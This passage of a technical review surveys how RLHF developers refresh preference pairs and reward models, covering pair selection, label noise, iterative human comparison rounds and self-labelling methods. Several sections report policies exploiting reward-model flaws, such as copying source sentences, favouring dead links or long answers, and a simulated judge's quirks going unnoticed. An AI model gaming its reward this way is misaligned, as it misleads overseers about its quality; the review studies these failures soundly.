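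Mistakes in ranking good responses therefore do much more harm than mistakes in ranking bad ones. Suppose the reward model ranks the top half of responses in reverse order and the rest correctly. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the trained policy would beat a random response from the starting policy about 60% of the time, compared with 90% if the reward model were correct. If the reward model reversed the bottom half instead, the figure would stay at about 90%. The formula assumes that the errors change only the order of the scores and not their overall distribution.

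The experiment used rubrics in place of a conventional reward model. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. GPT-4.1 wrote a first version of each rubric from the prompt alone, then compared two responses and added or refined criteria to tell them apart. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one medical case, two "great" responses were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for stating that the patient needed urgent imaging, which only one response did.

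The researchers checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 1,000 prompts. For the low-reward region, they compared responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy before training. For the high-reward region, they used Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns give the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B.

| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, high-reward region | Accuracy, low-reward region | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health |
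|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| 1 good | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| 1 great | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| 4 great | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 4 great and diverse | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

Ties count as errors, so accuracy can fall below 50%. One great pair improved accuracy by 5.5 points in the high-reward region and 0.5 in the low-reward region, whereas a good pair added a little under two points in each. With 1,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between good and great pairs in the low-reward region may be due to chance. The win rates rose in the same order for general, health and finance prompts. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics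 refined with four great and diverse pairs held their gains for much longer.

This is good evidence that errors among the best responses do the most damage. It is weaker evidence for labelling the policy's own best responses, because the great responses came from a much stronger model. In addition, GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results. A rubric can leave out the stronger model's style, but a conventional reward model may learn to reward it. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 responses from other models to the same number of on-policy ones, the resulting Bradley–Terry reward model was no better at guiding the policy.

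### Choosing the two responses

Iterative DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of about five responses that the policy writes to a prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses from 5 to 200. They found no steady improvement in any of four models, even though the winner should get better with more responses, and results got worse for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B.

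To find out why, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: those with the lowest and highest scores, and those scoring closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven can form 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each kind for each of the four models. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, for the pairs in which the preferred response was the highest-scoring one.

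| Starting model | Loser: lowest score | Loser: mean − 2 SD | Loser: mean | Loser: mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 16.8% | 19.1% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 43.1% | 48.1% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.9% | 19.6% | 17.3% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 33.5% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 19.8% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a loser about two standard deviations below the mean. Training with this loser beat training with the lowest-scoring response in all four cases, by 0.7 to 5.0 points. The exact position seems to matter less, since a loser at the mean did almost as well for the instruction-tuned Llama, though not for Mistral. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. The lowest of 200 responses may also be broken in a way the policy rarely repeats, so learning to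 avoid it would help little.

For everyday use, they suggest choosing the lowest-scoring of five samples as the loser and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the winner. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which again suggests that a wide range of scores works for the loser. With 400 samples, this rule reached 49.1% on the instruction-tuned Llama, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best sample with the worst. But an earlier group had reported 48.2% with the usual recipe and five samples. Most of the advantage therefore came from avoiding the harm from extreme losers, and the extra samples added little.

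The poor results in the last column seem to contradict *Chasing the Tail*, which found that comparing two great responses helped most. The results probably differ because the pairs have different uses. DPO lowers the probability of the loser relative to the winner, so pairing two of the policy's best responses pushes the policy away from one of them. The reward model may also have ranked the two in the wrong order. When the pairs are used to train a reward model or refine a rubric, the loser is only a point of comparison. Developers who collect labels for a reward model should therefore not copy a rule for choosing losers that worked for DPO.

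Another option is to write the rejected response deliberately, so that the label is known in advance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, includes a prompt template for generating "unpreferrable" responses as reward-model data. A strong model could in principle keep the topic, length and style of a good answer and insert one subtle error, so that the two responses differ only where the reward model needs to improve. If the error is obvious, the margin soon grows and the pair is no longer useful for training. The reward model may also learn to spot deliberate mistakes that the policy would never make.

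Selection can also happen after labelling. Wu and colleagues scored the usefulness of each of their 4,134 pairs at several points in training and found that the early and late rankings correlated at below 0.5. Their method, SAGE, therefore divides the dataset into a series of pools with a growing share of difficult pairs. At each stage, the current policy is used to score the pairs in the pool, and training uses only the highest-ranked ones. A good share to keep is 40–60%. They call this on-policy selection, although the policy writes no new responses.

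Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with SAGE averaged 37.3% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.1% when training used every pair. Single runs on three other models showed gains of 1.0 to 2.4 points. Both methods used old pairs, so the results don't show how either would compare with training on fresh ones.

SAGE's ranking starts from the squared gradient divided by the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes with the margin:

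(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p) / p = e^(−m).

For a single pair, this produces the same order as the gradient alone, with the worst errors first. The full score adds a value for each of the two responses and divides by their length, so the curvature term gives extra weight to a response that the policy gets badly wrong. This is reasonable in mathematics, where someone can check the answers, but riskier with human preferences. At a margin of 4, the gradient from a mistaken label is e^4, or about 55, times as large as the gradient from a correct one, so a rule that selects confident errors will also select annotators' mistakes.

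### Noisy labels and random pairs

Pairs from the frontier are hard to judge. Suppose the quality of the policy's responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The best and second-best of 16 responses then differ by about 0.5 on average, and judges would pick the better one 62% of the time at that gap. The best and worst differ by about 3.5 on average, a gap at which judges would be right 97% of the time.

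*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) observed the same effect in real data. The researchers had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, 12 times each, and sorted the pairs by the difference between the two responses' reward scores. In the fifth with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs and agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest differences, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40% of the pairs and agreed with the human labels less than 50% of the time.

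They then retrained the reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences. With Llama-2-7B as the policy, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's winning response in 89.8% of cases, compared with 80.1% when the reward model had trained on all pairs and 80.5% when it had trained on a random subset. Two other models gained about 5 and 11 points over training on all pairs. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Keeping too few pairs made results worse, and the researchers suspect that the reward model then learned an oversimplified preference.

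This is weaker evidence against preferring small margins than it appears, because a margin depends on which reward model measures it and when. Lin and colleagues measured the margins with one fully trained reward model and then trained another from scratch, which had yet to learn even the easy pairs. A reward model in its fourth refresh round has already learned them. The Bradley–Terry formula also allows for people disagreeing about close pairs, so their disagreement means that the reward model needs more labels but does not bias the result. The finding does justify dropping the closest pairs when building a first reward model. It is little help in choosing which pairs to add in later rounds, because all the responses came from a fixed dataset.

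A more practical objection is that careful selection may not be worth the trouble. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection in online DPO, where the current policy keeps writing new responses and a judge labels some of the pairs. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit score. Both methods used the same number of labels. The policies had up to 7 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

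Active selection did help with Gemma-2B, a small model that was prone to collapse. On harmlessness data with one of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs failed badly. Active selection hardly changed the accuracy. This benefit mostly disappeared with stronger base models, including Qwen3-1.7B, which is smaller than Gemma-2B.

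Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which favoured pairs with large predicted differences. Selecting responses of similar quality but different strengths might work better. Their result also doesn't support reusing old pairs, since both the active method and random selection used fresh responses. They suggest random selection did so well because almost any pair from the current policy was informative.

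That would also explain why Wu and colleagues found the opposite in a fixed dataset, where SAGE beat a random subset of the same size by 1.8 to 5.0 points. Old datasets contain many pairs that the policy has already mastered, and leaving them out helps. SAGE also used the existing labels to choose pairs, so it could pick those the policy was getting wrong. Before labelling, a developer can see only whether two scores are close or far apart.

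This evidence favours drawing random pairs from the current policy's responses as the default for a refresh round, after removing duplicates and prompts on which the responses do not differ. These checks take little work. A more elaborate method should replace this default only if it performs better with the same labelling budget. The 20-fold slowdown from active selection would matter less with human judges, who take much longer than a reward model to answer.

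## Collecting new human comparisons in rounds

Sampling new pairs from the current policy costs little, but people still have to read and judge them. Developers want to know how much a round of new labels improves the policy and how often to pay for one.

### Early experiments

Researchers collected comparisons repeatedly before anyone used them to train language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. People compared clips of the policy's behaviour while it was training, and their choices were used to update the reward model. Results were poor when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, the reward model learned only part of the task from the early clips, so the policy sometimes learned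 to avoid losing points but not to score, and rallies went on endlessly.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran the same comparison on text. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and labellers chose the best of four responses. In the offline version, the original model wrote all four. In the online version, the current policy wrote new ones throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. They collected three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point of training. The table shows how often labellers preferred the policy trained with online collection.

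| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story positively | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story vividly | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Fresh responses made no difference to style but seemed to help with summaries, perhaps partly because the policy changed so much. The original model opened 10% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, and the trained policy opened 78% that way. A reward model trained only on the original model's summaries would have seen few examples of such copying.

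Noise could also explain much of the gap. The training with human labels was too expensive to repeat, and on Reddit posts the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 71%, for the online policy on Reddit posts.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into practical problems when they collected comparisons while training both the reward model and the policy. A bug in one component broke the whole training process, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. They recommended working in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains, which is essentially the refresh round that developers use today.

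Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran two such rounds with an agent in a simulated playroom. People asked it to build towers, and raters marked the moments when it made progress or went wrong. The first 55,000 episodes came from an agent that had only imitated people. An agent trained on those marks then produced another 66,000 episodes, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new agent on both sets. Each round produced a better agent, and the second scored higher than humans on the same test. But the second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, and the researchers didn't train an agent on 121,000 episodes from the first agent alone, so the second round's improvement could have come from newer data, more data, or both.

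### Weekly rounds for a chat assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did try to separate them. At Anthropic, crowdworkers talked with models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They first made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons on a model that had not been through RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to select the best of usually 16 responses, and collected another 52,000 comparisons on the selected responses. Finally, over about five weeks, the crowdworkers made 22,000 comparisons of responses from policies trained with RLHF.

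Each round in those five weeks took about a week. The researchers trained the best policy they could and deployed it to the crowdworkers to collect new comparisons. They mixed these with the existing comparisons, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those models to train new policies. They had noticed that their reward models became unreliable at high scores and believed this was because the data contained too few high-scoring responses, which a policy trained to earn high scores should supply.

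A single policy may supply too little variety for comparisons, because RLHF makes a policy's responses more alike. Bai and colleagues therefore often deployed several policies at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different rounds, which meant that some responses came from slightly older policies. Crowdworkers could then compare responses from two different policies, and their choices helped measure which policy was better. The researchers were sure of this benefit, but said only that deploying several policies "perhaps" made the data more diverse.

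Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final policies to those trained without the last 22,000 comparisons, but the final policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer test, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings. One used the original 44,000 comparisons, and the other used a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original model, the best-of-16 responses and the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

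Of the experiments with real human labels, this one comes closest to testing premise 3 directly, but its result has several possible explanations. Only a third of the mixed dataset came from RLHF policies. The best-of-16 responses were better than average, but the original model had written them, so the gain may come more from good candidates than from a recent policy. Some of the prompts for reinforcement learning came from the comparisons, so the set of prompts differed between the two runs. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, which would make the later labels more reliable. The experiment also had only one policy on each side.

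A reward model trained on fresh comparisons also stopped predicting the crowdworkers' preferences accurately as the policies trained. The researchers attribute a significant part of this loss of accuracy to the change in the policies' responses, which means a policy can change enough within a single round to make a new reward model inaccurate.

New pairs help only if they contain the kind of response the policy needs to learn. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful of its two responses, so each conversation got worse. After the first turn, the data therefore contained hardly any examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Earlier policies had learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. More rounds of the same task would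 not have supplied the missing examples. The researchers planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes a similar routine. Annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, and the developers collected pairs with the latest versions of the chat model before each new round of tuning. They warned that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it is never trained on the new kind of response. Their account is useful evidence of practice, but they did not test the warning in a controlled experiment.

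### What to carry over between rounds

Each round leaves behind preference pairs, a reward model and a policy, and developers have to decide what to do with them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the options in a simulation. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

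1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model labels the better one.
2. A new reward model trains on the newest 1,000 pairs, on all the pairs so far, or on a sample from all rounds that keeps the dataset the same size.
3. The researchers use the new reward model alone or combine it with the earlier ones.
4. The policy trains with PPO for 6,000 steps, starting from the supervised model, from the previous policy, or from a point between the two.

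To compare ways of combining the pairs, the researchers restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round and used only the newest reward model. In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point, and eventually became negative. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances, whichever pairs the reward model had trained on.

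The most informative result is for the reward model trained on the newest pairs alone. It had no more data than the first round's reward model, and the policy trained with it began from the same starting point. The candidates came from the policy trained in the third round instead of from the supervised model, and the outcome was much better. This supports premise 3 more directly than the experiment at Anthropic does, although the evidence is only four training runs with small models and a simulated labeller.

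It also suggests that new pairs may help more because they resemble what the policy will write later in the round than because the current policy wrote them. The researchers had just reset the policy to the supervised model, so when training began, the newest pairs did not match its responses at all. They matched the kind of response that training was about to push it towards.

Keeping every pair worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round this meant training on 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000, and more data reduces overoptimisation in any case. With the dataset size held constant, a sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest pairs alone, so the old pairs seem to have been worth keeping even when they displaced new ones. Retraining on everything takes more computing, because over four rounds the reward models process 10,000 pairs in total (1,000,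 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000), compared with 4,000 if each is trained only on the newest. This matters less with human labels because, as Ziegler and colleagues pointed out, they are so expensive that the dataset stays small.

Combining reward models was a poor substitute for combining data. Wolf and colleagues separately tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods did much better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or lowest score did nearly as well as keeping all the pairs. However, both methods require a score from every reward model for each response, so training the policy takes more computation with each round.

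The policy's starting point in each round mattered most. Restarting from the supervised model was most reliable. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite a new reward model each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking variety of its responses, which would also leave little contrast between the responses in each new pair.

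The researchers also tried a compromise that averages the parameters of the previous starting point and the policy trained from it. Results improved each round, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover under this method either. The method did much better with the larger reward models, and the researchers think it might eventually overtake restarting, because a policy that returns to the supervised model every time can't build on its earlier training.

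Ackermann and colleagues had more success than Wolf and colleagues when they continued training the same policy from one round to the next. This may be because their policies had overoptimised less by the end of each round. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty and trained for a fixed number of steps, so their policies were often well past their peak performance when the next round started. They conclude that early stopping matters if the policy is not restarted between rounds. A developer can reasonably continue from a policy that is still improving, but should replace one that has begun to overoptimise with an earlier version.

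For most methods, the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant. Comparing the full distributions of scores revealed more overoptimisation than comparing averages did. At large KL divergences, the reward model's scores still differed from the gold model's in every round, including rounds in which the averages were close. The plateau after three rounds is unlikely to be a general rule, because the larger reward models did better throughout and the small ones may have reached the limit of what they could represent.

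### When fresh pairs are too narrow

Work on simulated robots gives reasons both for and against collecting only comparisons of recent behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the usual ways of choosing clips for people to compare often pick behaviour that the current policy no longer shows, which wastes their answers. It proposes asking about recently collected behaviour instead. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also choose behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce. But they warn that feedback of this kind alone can be too local. The reward model overfits to the early answers, and the policy then overestimates how much reward its actions will bring.

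Their method, PoLiCER, addresses this by selectively resetting the reward model and the network that predicts future reward. It outperformed earlier methods on walking and object-handling tasks. Language model training usually includes a cruder version of this safeguard. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model from the original language model each time, using all the labels collected so far. Wolf and colleagues also trained a new reward model in every round. Early answers then remain in the data, but the reward model does not start from weights fitted only to those answers.

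A narrow dataset can also go unnoticed while the policy is doing well. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing a finished reward model and using it to train a new policy from scratch. The main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The number of comparisons stayed constant, but the first policy trained for longer between collections in some runs than in others, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps per run. With more training, the first policy ran better, but the new policy ran worse.

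The comparisons may explain this. Nearly all the comparisons from an 8-million-step run showed good running, while those from a 1-million-step run ranged from bad to good. The researchers suspect that the longer run's comparisons left the reward model unable to guide a new policy through the stages between bad and good running. They did not see the same effect of longer training in a simpler grid-like environment. New policies often failed there because a single reward model gave far too high a score to places the first policy had rarely visited. Averaging five reward models eliminated these failures.

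This matters for RLHF because developers who restart from the supervised model also use a reward model to train a policy other than the one that supplied the latest pairs. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, a reward model trained only on the newest pairs worked well for this. A supervised language model already writes competent text, whereas the robot began with random movements, so the reward model had to guide the policy through less improvement. Adding the older pairs still improved the results, as one would expect if the policy needs some guidance to regain the level it had reached before the restart.

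*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the test with more encouraging results. It uses feedback to correct flawed reward functions, then trains new policies on the corrected versions. These policies performed close to optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the original one had. The paper recommends training for about as many steps as were used during the repair. In RLHF, the same caution would mean collecting new comparisons along the way when reusing an old reward model for a much longer run.

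### How short a round can be

If a policy can change so much within a week-long round that its reward model no longer judges it accurately, shorter rounds should help. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* tests much shorter ones. In the version with periodic retraining, the researchers collected 25,600 comparisons before training each new policy. In the online version, they update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, without starting either from scratch. They tested these methods on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured how often its responses beat those of the supervised model on 1,000 new prompts.

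The best online version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000, so it reached that level before the periodic version would have replaced its first policy. Short rounds account for only part of this tenfold saving. The best online version also selected the pairs about which its reward model was most uncertain, and all the online versions trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline version used random pairs. The researchers report large gains from both online learning and the selection of uncertain pairs.

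They also predict that 1 million labels would eventually do the work of 1 billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to each method,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which it equals 50%, and b determines how quickly it rises. Two methods have the same win rate when (n₁/a₁)^b₁ = (n₂/a₂)^b₂. The number of offline labels needed to keep up therefore grows as the number of online labels raised to the power b₁/b₂, with 1 standing for the online method. Going from 20,000 to 1 million online labels is a 50-fold increase, and going from 200,000 to 1 billion offline labels is a 5,000-fold increase, which implies a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold. No experiment with more than 200,000 offline labels constrains that figure, so the thousandfold saving is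 much less certain than the tenfold one.

The labeller was another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted its scores for the two responses into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, then used that probability to draw a choice at random. Its choices were therefore noisy, but the noise had exactly the form assumed by the reward model trained on them. Its scoring never changed, and it could label a pair immediately. The same simulated labeller also calculated the win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would have looked better, and nothing in the evaluation would have revealed the problem.

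Such short rounds would be awkward with human labellers. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and if each batch took an hour to come back, training would stall for a total of 13 days. Bai and colleagues collected a similar number in about five weekly rounds, which left time to check the labellers' work. Ziegler and colleagues reduced the delays by keeping at least 1,000 requests open, but they had trouble with quality control while doing so.

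Frequent updates brought a technical problem too. In earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could return to a policy saved before the collapse or lower the learning rate, but both remedies limited how good the policy became. The researchers behind *Efficient Exploration at Scale* prevented the collapse with a small change to the policy update. For each pair, the push on a response's log-probability is

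p − 1/2 + ε,

where p is the reward model's probability that this response beats the other one, and ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. They apply the update to both responses. If p is 0.7 for the better response and there is no nudge, the pushes are +0.2 and −0.2. With an ε of 0.05 they become +0.25 and −0.15.

The paper shows that this works but doesn't explain why the earlier methods failed. One plausible cause is the problem Lambert describes in DPO, where training lowers the probability of both responses. The nudge would counteract this by making the policy slightly more likely to write what it has just written. If so, the collapse came from the policy update, and fresher labels could not have prevented it.

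### When people struggle to rank the best responses

All of this assumes that people can tell which of two good responses is better. Labellers often disagree even on ordinary responses. In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, people picked the best of four responses, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs, where guessing would produce 50%.

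Comparing responses gets harder as policies improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses had high scores, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 74% for the original model's responses to 67% for those of the RLHF policies. Good responses are also rarer in the data and closer together in quality, so labeller error need not explain the drop. For these reasons, the researchers expected diminishing returns from further training, but they also saw a case for collecting more pairs of good responses.

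Random labelling mistakes make refreshing preference data more expensive, but they don't prevent it from working. If a labeller accidentally gives the wrong answer to a fraction e of comparisons, the information in a label for two closely matched responses is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². If the error rate rises from 10% in an early round to 30% in a later one, this factor falls from 0.64 to 0.16, and the developer needs four times as many labels for the same improvement in the reward model.

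Mistakes that labellers share are worse, because more labels only reinforce them in the reward model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to summarise text, for example, they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. The policy ended up copying whole sentences almost all the time from news articles and 71% of the time from Reddit posts. Labellers preferred its summaries to those written by people in 84% and 96% of cases, respectively. Online collection did not correct the fault, because labellers favoured copying again in every new batch and the researchers noticed too late.

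Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Simulations with a gold reward model cannot reveal this kind of failure, because in them the labeller's preference is correct by definition. Before paying for another round, a developer should have experts recheck a sample of the latest pairs with more time and access to sources. If the experts reverse many of the labels, better instructions or better-qualified labellers will help more than a newer policy.

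Some responses may eventually be too complex for people to compare unaided. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* suggests that an AI system could then explain why one response is better, and a person would check the reasoning instead of judging both responses from scratch.

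## Updating the reward without new human labels

A refresh round needs labels for the policy's new responses. If people don't provide them, they have to come from another model, the reward model's own scores, or an assumption about which response is better. A developer can trust such a method only as far as there is reason to expect its labels to be correct for responses that no person has compared.

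### Two earlier answers

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model in place of human labellers. Normally that model compares pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model on its choices. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, pointed out that this reward model goes stale too, because its training responses come from the initial policy. Their alternative, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the researchers compute the average rating from the probability P(i) that the judge gives to each number i:

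s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10).

A judge split evenly between ratings of 7 and 8 gives an s of 7.5, so the reward can reflect finer differences than the ten ratings alone could. The value of s is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Human evaluators preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size. They preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to ordinary RLAIF's 60% of the time. Direct RLAIF may do better because it avoids a stale reward model, but a reward model that imitates a judge also loses some of the judge's detail, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The information in the reward comes from the judge's earlier training. The judge wasn't fitted to the old policy's responses, but it may still be inaccurate on the new ones. On a helpfulness task, the judge was the same model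 as the initial policy, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) retrained the reward model once using the trained policy's responses. They sampled ten responses to each instruction from the policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, they made a synthetic pair, with that group's highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a random response from another group as the rejected one. They then trained a new reward model on the human and synthetic pairs together and used it to train a new policy, starting from the supervised model.

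These labels assume that the policy's most frequent answer is the right one. This is reasonable for many factual questions, but if the policy consistently gives the same wrong answer, the labels will favor that answer. The gains were small. Human evaluators preferred the new policy to a reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO, and with 805 instructions each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A variant that used no synthetic labels and only trained the reward model to represent two responses to the same prompt similarly reached 56.5%.

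### A policy and a reward model that train each other

Another way to get a label is from the order of training. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that a newly trained policy writes better responses than its predecessor. Their method works as follows:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt. The reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.
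2. From the saved versions of the new policy, the researchers choose the one that most often outscores the previous policy on 2,000 prompts. They stop if it wins less than 60% of the time.
3. The old and new policies answer another set of prompts, and the new policy's response automatically counts as the winner.
4. The researchers discard a pair if the current reward model prefers the old response by a clear margin (at least one standard deviation of the old responses' scores).
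5. They retrain the original reward model on the remaining pairs, together with pairs from step 1, and return to step 1.

The main experiment had two policy updates, with one reward model update between them. The baseline, iterative DPO, kept the original reward model and used the whole dataset for three policy updates. The table shows win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for response length.

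| Method | Policy updates | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 0 | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Iterative DPO, fixed reward model | 1 | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| Iterative DPO, fixed reward model | 2 | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| Iterative DPO, fixed reward model | 3 | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Mutual-Taught | 1 | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| Mutual-Taught | 2 | 54.1% | 38.4% |

Mutual-Taught finished 6.9 and 3.7 points ahead of iterative DPO, but it already led by 4.8 and 3.6 points after the first policy update, when both methods were still using the original reward model. Updating the reward model therefore can't explain this early lead, which accounts for nearly all of the final difference on Arena-Hard. The cause may be the selection of the best saved version or the lower learning rate used for iterative DPO.

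Two other tests better isolate the reward model's effect. When the researchers retrained it only on pairs it had labelled, the final policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 points lower on Arena-Hard. They also used each reward model to train a different policy, Mistral-7B, in a single round of DPO. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. Pairs of old and new responses therefore seem to improve a reward model moderately.

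The labels are right on average as long as training improves the policy. But step 1 trains the policy to earn high scores from the same reward model that step 5 will retrain. If the reward model overrates long answers, the new policy will write longer ones, and step 3 will label them as better. The filter in step 4 can't remove these labels, because the flawed reward model scores the longer answers much higher. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the cycle continues indefinitely.

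### A reward model that labels its own data

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that adds a second output to the reward model instead of comparing policies. This output uses only the prompt to estimate the average score of the current policy's responses. If the estimate is 1.5 and a response scores 2.1, SAVE treats the response as 0.6 above average.

At each training step, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The researchers leave out responses whose scores are too close to the estimated average score, using a threshold that loosens during training. They also skip prompts whose remaining responses all score above the average or all score below it. They then train the reward model to raise scores that are above the average and lower those that are below it. Finally, they refit the estimate to the group's actual average and train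 the policy on the same responses with their new scores.

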